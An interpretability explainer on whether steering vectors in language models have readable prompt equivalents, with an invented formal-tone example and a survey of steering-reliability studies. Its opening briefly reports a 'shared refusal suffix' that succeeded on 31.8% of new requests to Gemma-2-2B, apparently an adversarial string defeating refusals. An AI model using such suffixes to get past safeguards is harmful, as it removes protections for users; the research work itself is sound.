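Strings can also be tested on new questions and other models, where a string that depends on quirks should fail. The shared refusal suffix for Gemma-2-2B worked on 31.8% of new requests to that model but on none to Gemma-2-9B. The comparison between models can only test behaviour, because their activation spaces differ.

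There is no obvious way to avoid running the candidates. Bazzani and Mossing cite a comparison in which several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we build a "formal tone" vector from 300 pairs of formal and casual letters, and steering with it makes 78% of answers formal. The numbers in this example are invented. We measure a prompt's mismatch as the squared distance between its activations and the target activations, scaled so that an empty prompt scores 100.

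| Text added to the question | Mismatch | Formal answers, new questions | Formal answers, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 20-token string from the search | 55 | 74% | 18% |
| "Answer formally" | 94 | 88% | 91% |
| "Answer like a bank writing to a customer" | 58 | 81% | 85% |

The sentence about the bank reduces the mismatch nearly as much as the gibberish does. The obvious instruction makes answers formal but hardly reduces the mismatch, so if we had tried only that and the search, we might have decided that the vector can't be put into words. When we go back to the 300 pairs, we find that most of the formal letters came from banks.

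We then check whether the vector has a banking effect. On questions about cooking and travel, 30% of the steered answers mention accounts or fees, compared with 1% of answers prompted with "Answer formally" and 34% of those prompted with the sentence about the bank. So the vector mixes formality with banking, and its label describes only the formality.

Next we give the search the activations that "Answer formally" produces. That instruction has a mismatch of zero, but the search ends at 40 with another unreadable string, so it evidently misses readable solutions even when a perfect one exists. For five random vectors of the same length, the mismatch never falls below 85, and the answers are no more formal than usual. The 55 in the table is therefore partly due to our vector, not just to the flexibility of 20 tokens.

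The string contains "Sincerely" and a fragment of "IBAN" (international bank account number), and deleting these tokens helps explain how it works. Deleting "Sincerely" cuts formal answers from 74% to 25% but raises the mismatch only from 55 to 57. Deleting the "IBAN" fragment raises the mismatch to 75 and leaves the answers formal. So the string's formality comes from "Sincerely", which has little to do with the vector, while much of its match comes from the banking vocabulary.

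The sentence about the bank isn't a precise inverse either. Suppose the activations for two wordings of the same instruction, "Answer formally" and "Use a formal tone", differ by 15 on the same scale. The sentence's mismatch of 58 is much larger. It describes the vector's main effect well, but it doesn't put the model in nearly the same state.

The conclusion would change if no sentence had scored below 90 while a soft prompt reached 5. We could then split the vector into parts and write sentences for each. If those sentences scored around 40 on their own parts, the mixture would be the main problem. If they also stayed near 90, and paragraphs did no better than sentences, the most likely explanation would be the lack of a good short description.

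### Six concepts so far

Researchers have looked for prompts that match or replace steering vectors for about six concepts: German, refusal, an evil persona, sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for quick gains. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Researchers have used gradient-guided search to try to match the full steered activations only for German and refusal, and even those two gave quite different results.

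There appears to be no larger survey of this kind. The study with 334 difference-of-means vectors produced texts that activate a vector, and Bazzani and Mossing produced descriptions, but neither tested whether prompting with the text has the same effect as adding the vector. Bazzani and Mossing dropped "xylophones" from their original 58 concepts because adding its vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones, so even a vector made for a concrete noun can fail to make the model talk about it.

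### Vectors with no consistent effect

Some steering vectors have no consistent effect that a text instruction could describe. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 behaviours, including personality traits and political attitudes, on Llama 2 7B. Each test question had two possible answers, and they measured whether steering increased the model's preference for the one that showed the behaviour.

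Steering moved the model in the intended direction on average, but in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. At 50%, reading the vector as an instruction to show more of the behaviour would predict the direction of its effect no better than chance. A prompt with the same effect would have to encourage the behaviour on some questions and discourage it on others, with no obvious rule for which.

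The cause seems to lie in the examples. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual differences averaged to make a vector point in similar directions. Suppose 250 differences have the same length and are all at right angles to each other. Each has a cosine similarity of 1/√250, or about 0.06, with their average. We can still add this average to a model's activations, but it represents hardly anything that the examples have in common.

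More examples don't necessarily help. Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of this work, that most vectors made from about 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector made from 500. The reliability tests used 250 pairs, so noise in the average is unlikely to be the main problem. Braun argues that a single direction is too simple to represent some of these behaviours.

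The same behaviour can also have several different vectors. Braun and colleagues built vectors in seven ways, some with written instructions or worked examples and some without. The vectors worked about equally well, but the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At 0.07, two vectors of length 10 give target activations 13.6 apart. A prompt whose activation is within 5 of one target must be at least 8.6 from the other, so no sentence can closely match both, however well it describes the behaviour.

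Some of the failures could come from a poor choice of layer or strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that most studies try only one layer and strength, or a few chosen by hand, so a concept that looks hard to steer might be steerable at another layer. But this can't explain every failure, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which many behaviours couldn't be steered at any layer or strength, and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

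A model can also represent a concept in a form that steering doesn't affect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a linear readout recovers a concept from the activations. In five models, this score correlated with how strongly steering worked at 0.86 to 0.91. For factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero and steering had no effect, although a nonlinear readout could still recover the concepts. Searching for a prompt that imitates such a vector would be pointless, because an empty prompt already has the same effect.

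It therefore makes sense to measure how often a vector has the intended effect on new questions before searching for wording that matches it. The German vector passed this check easily. Vectors for some of the 36 behaviours would clearly fail it, so the success with German is weak evidence of how often a typical steering vector has a readable equivalent.
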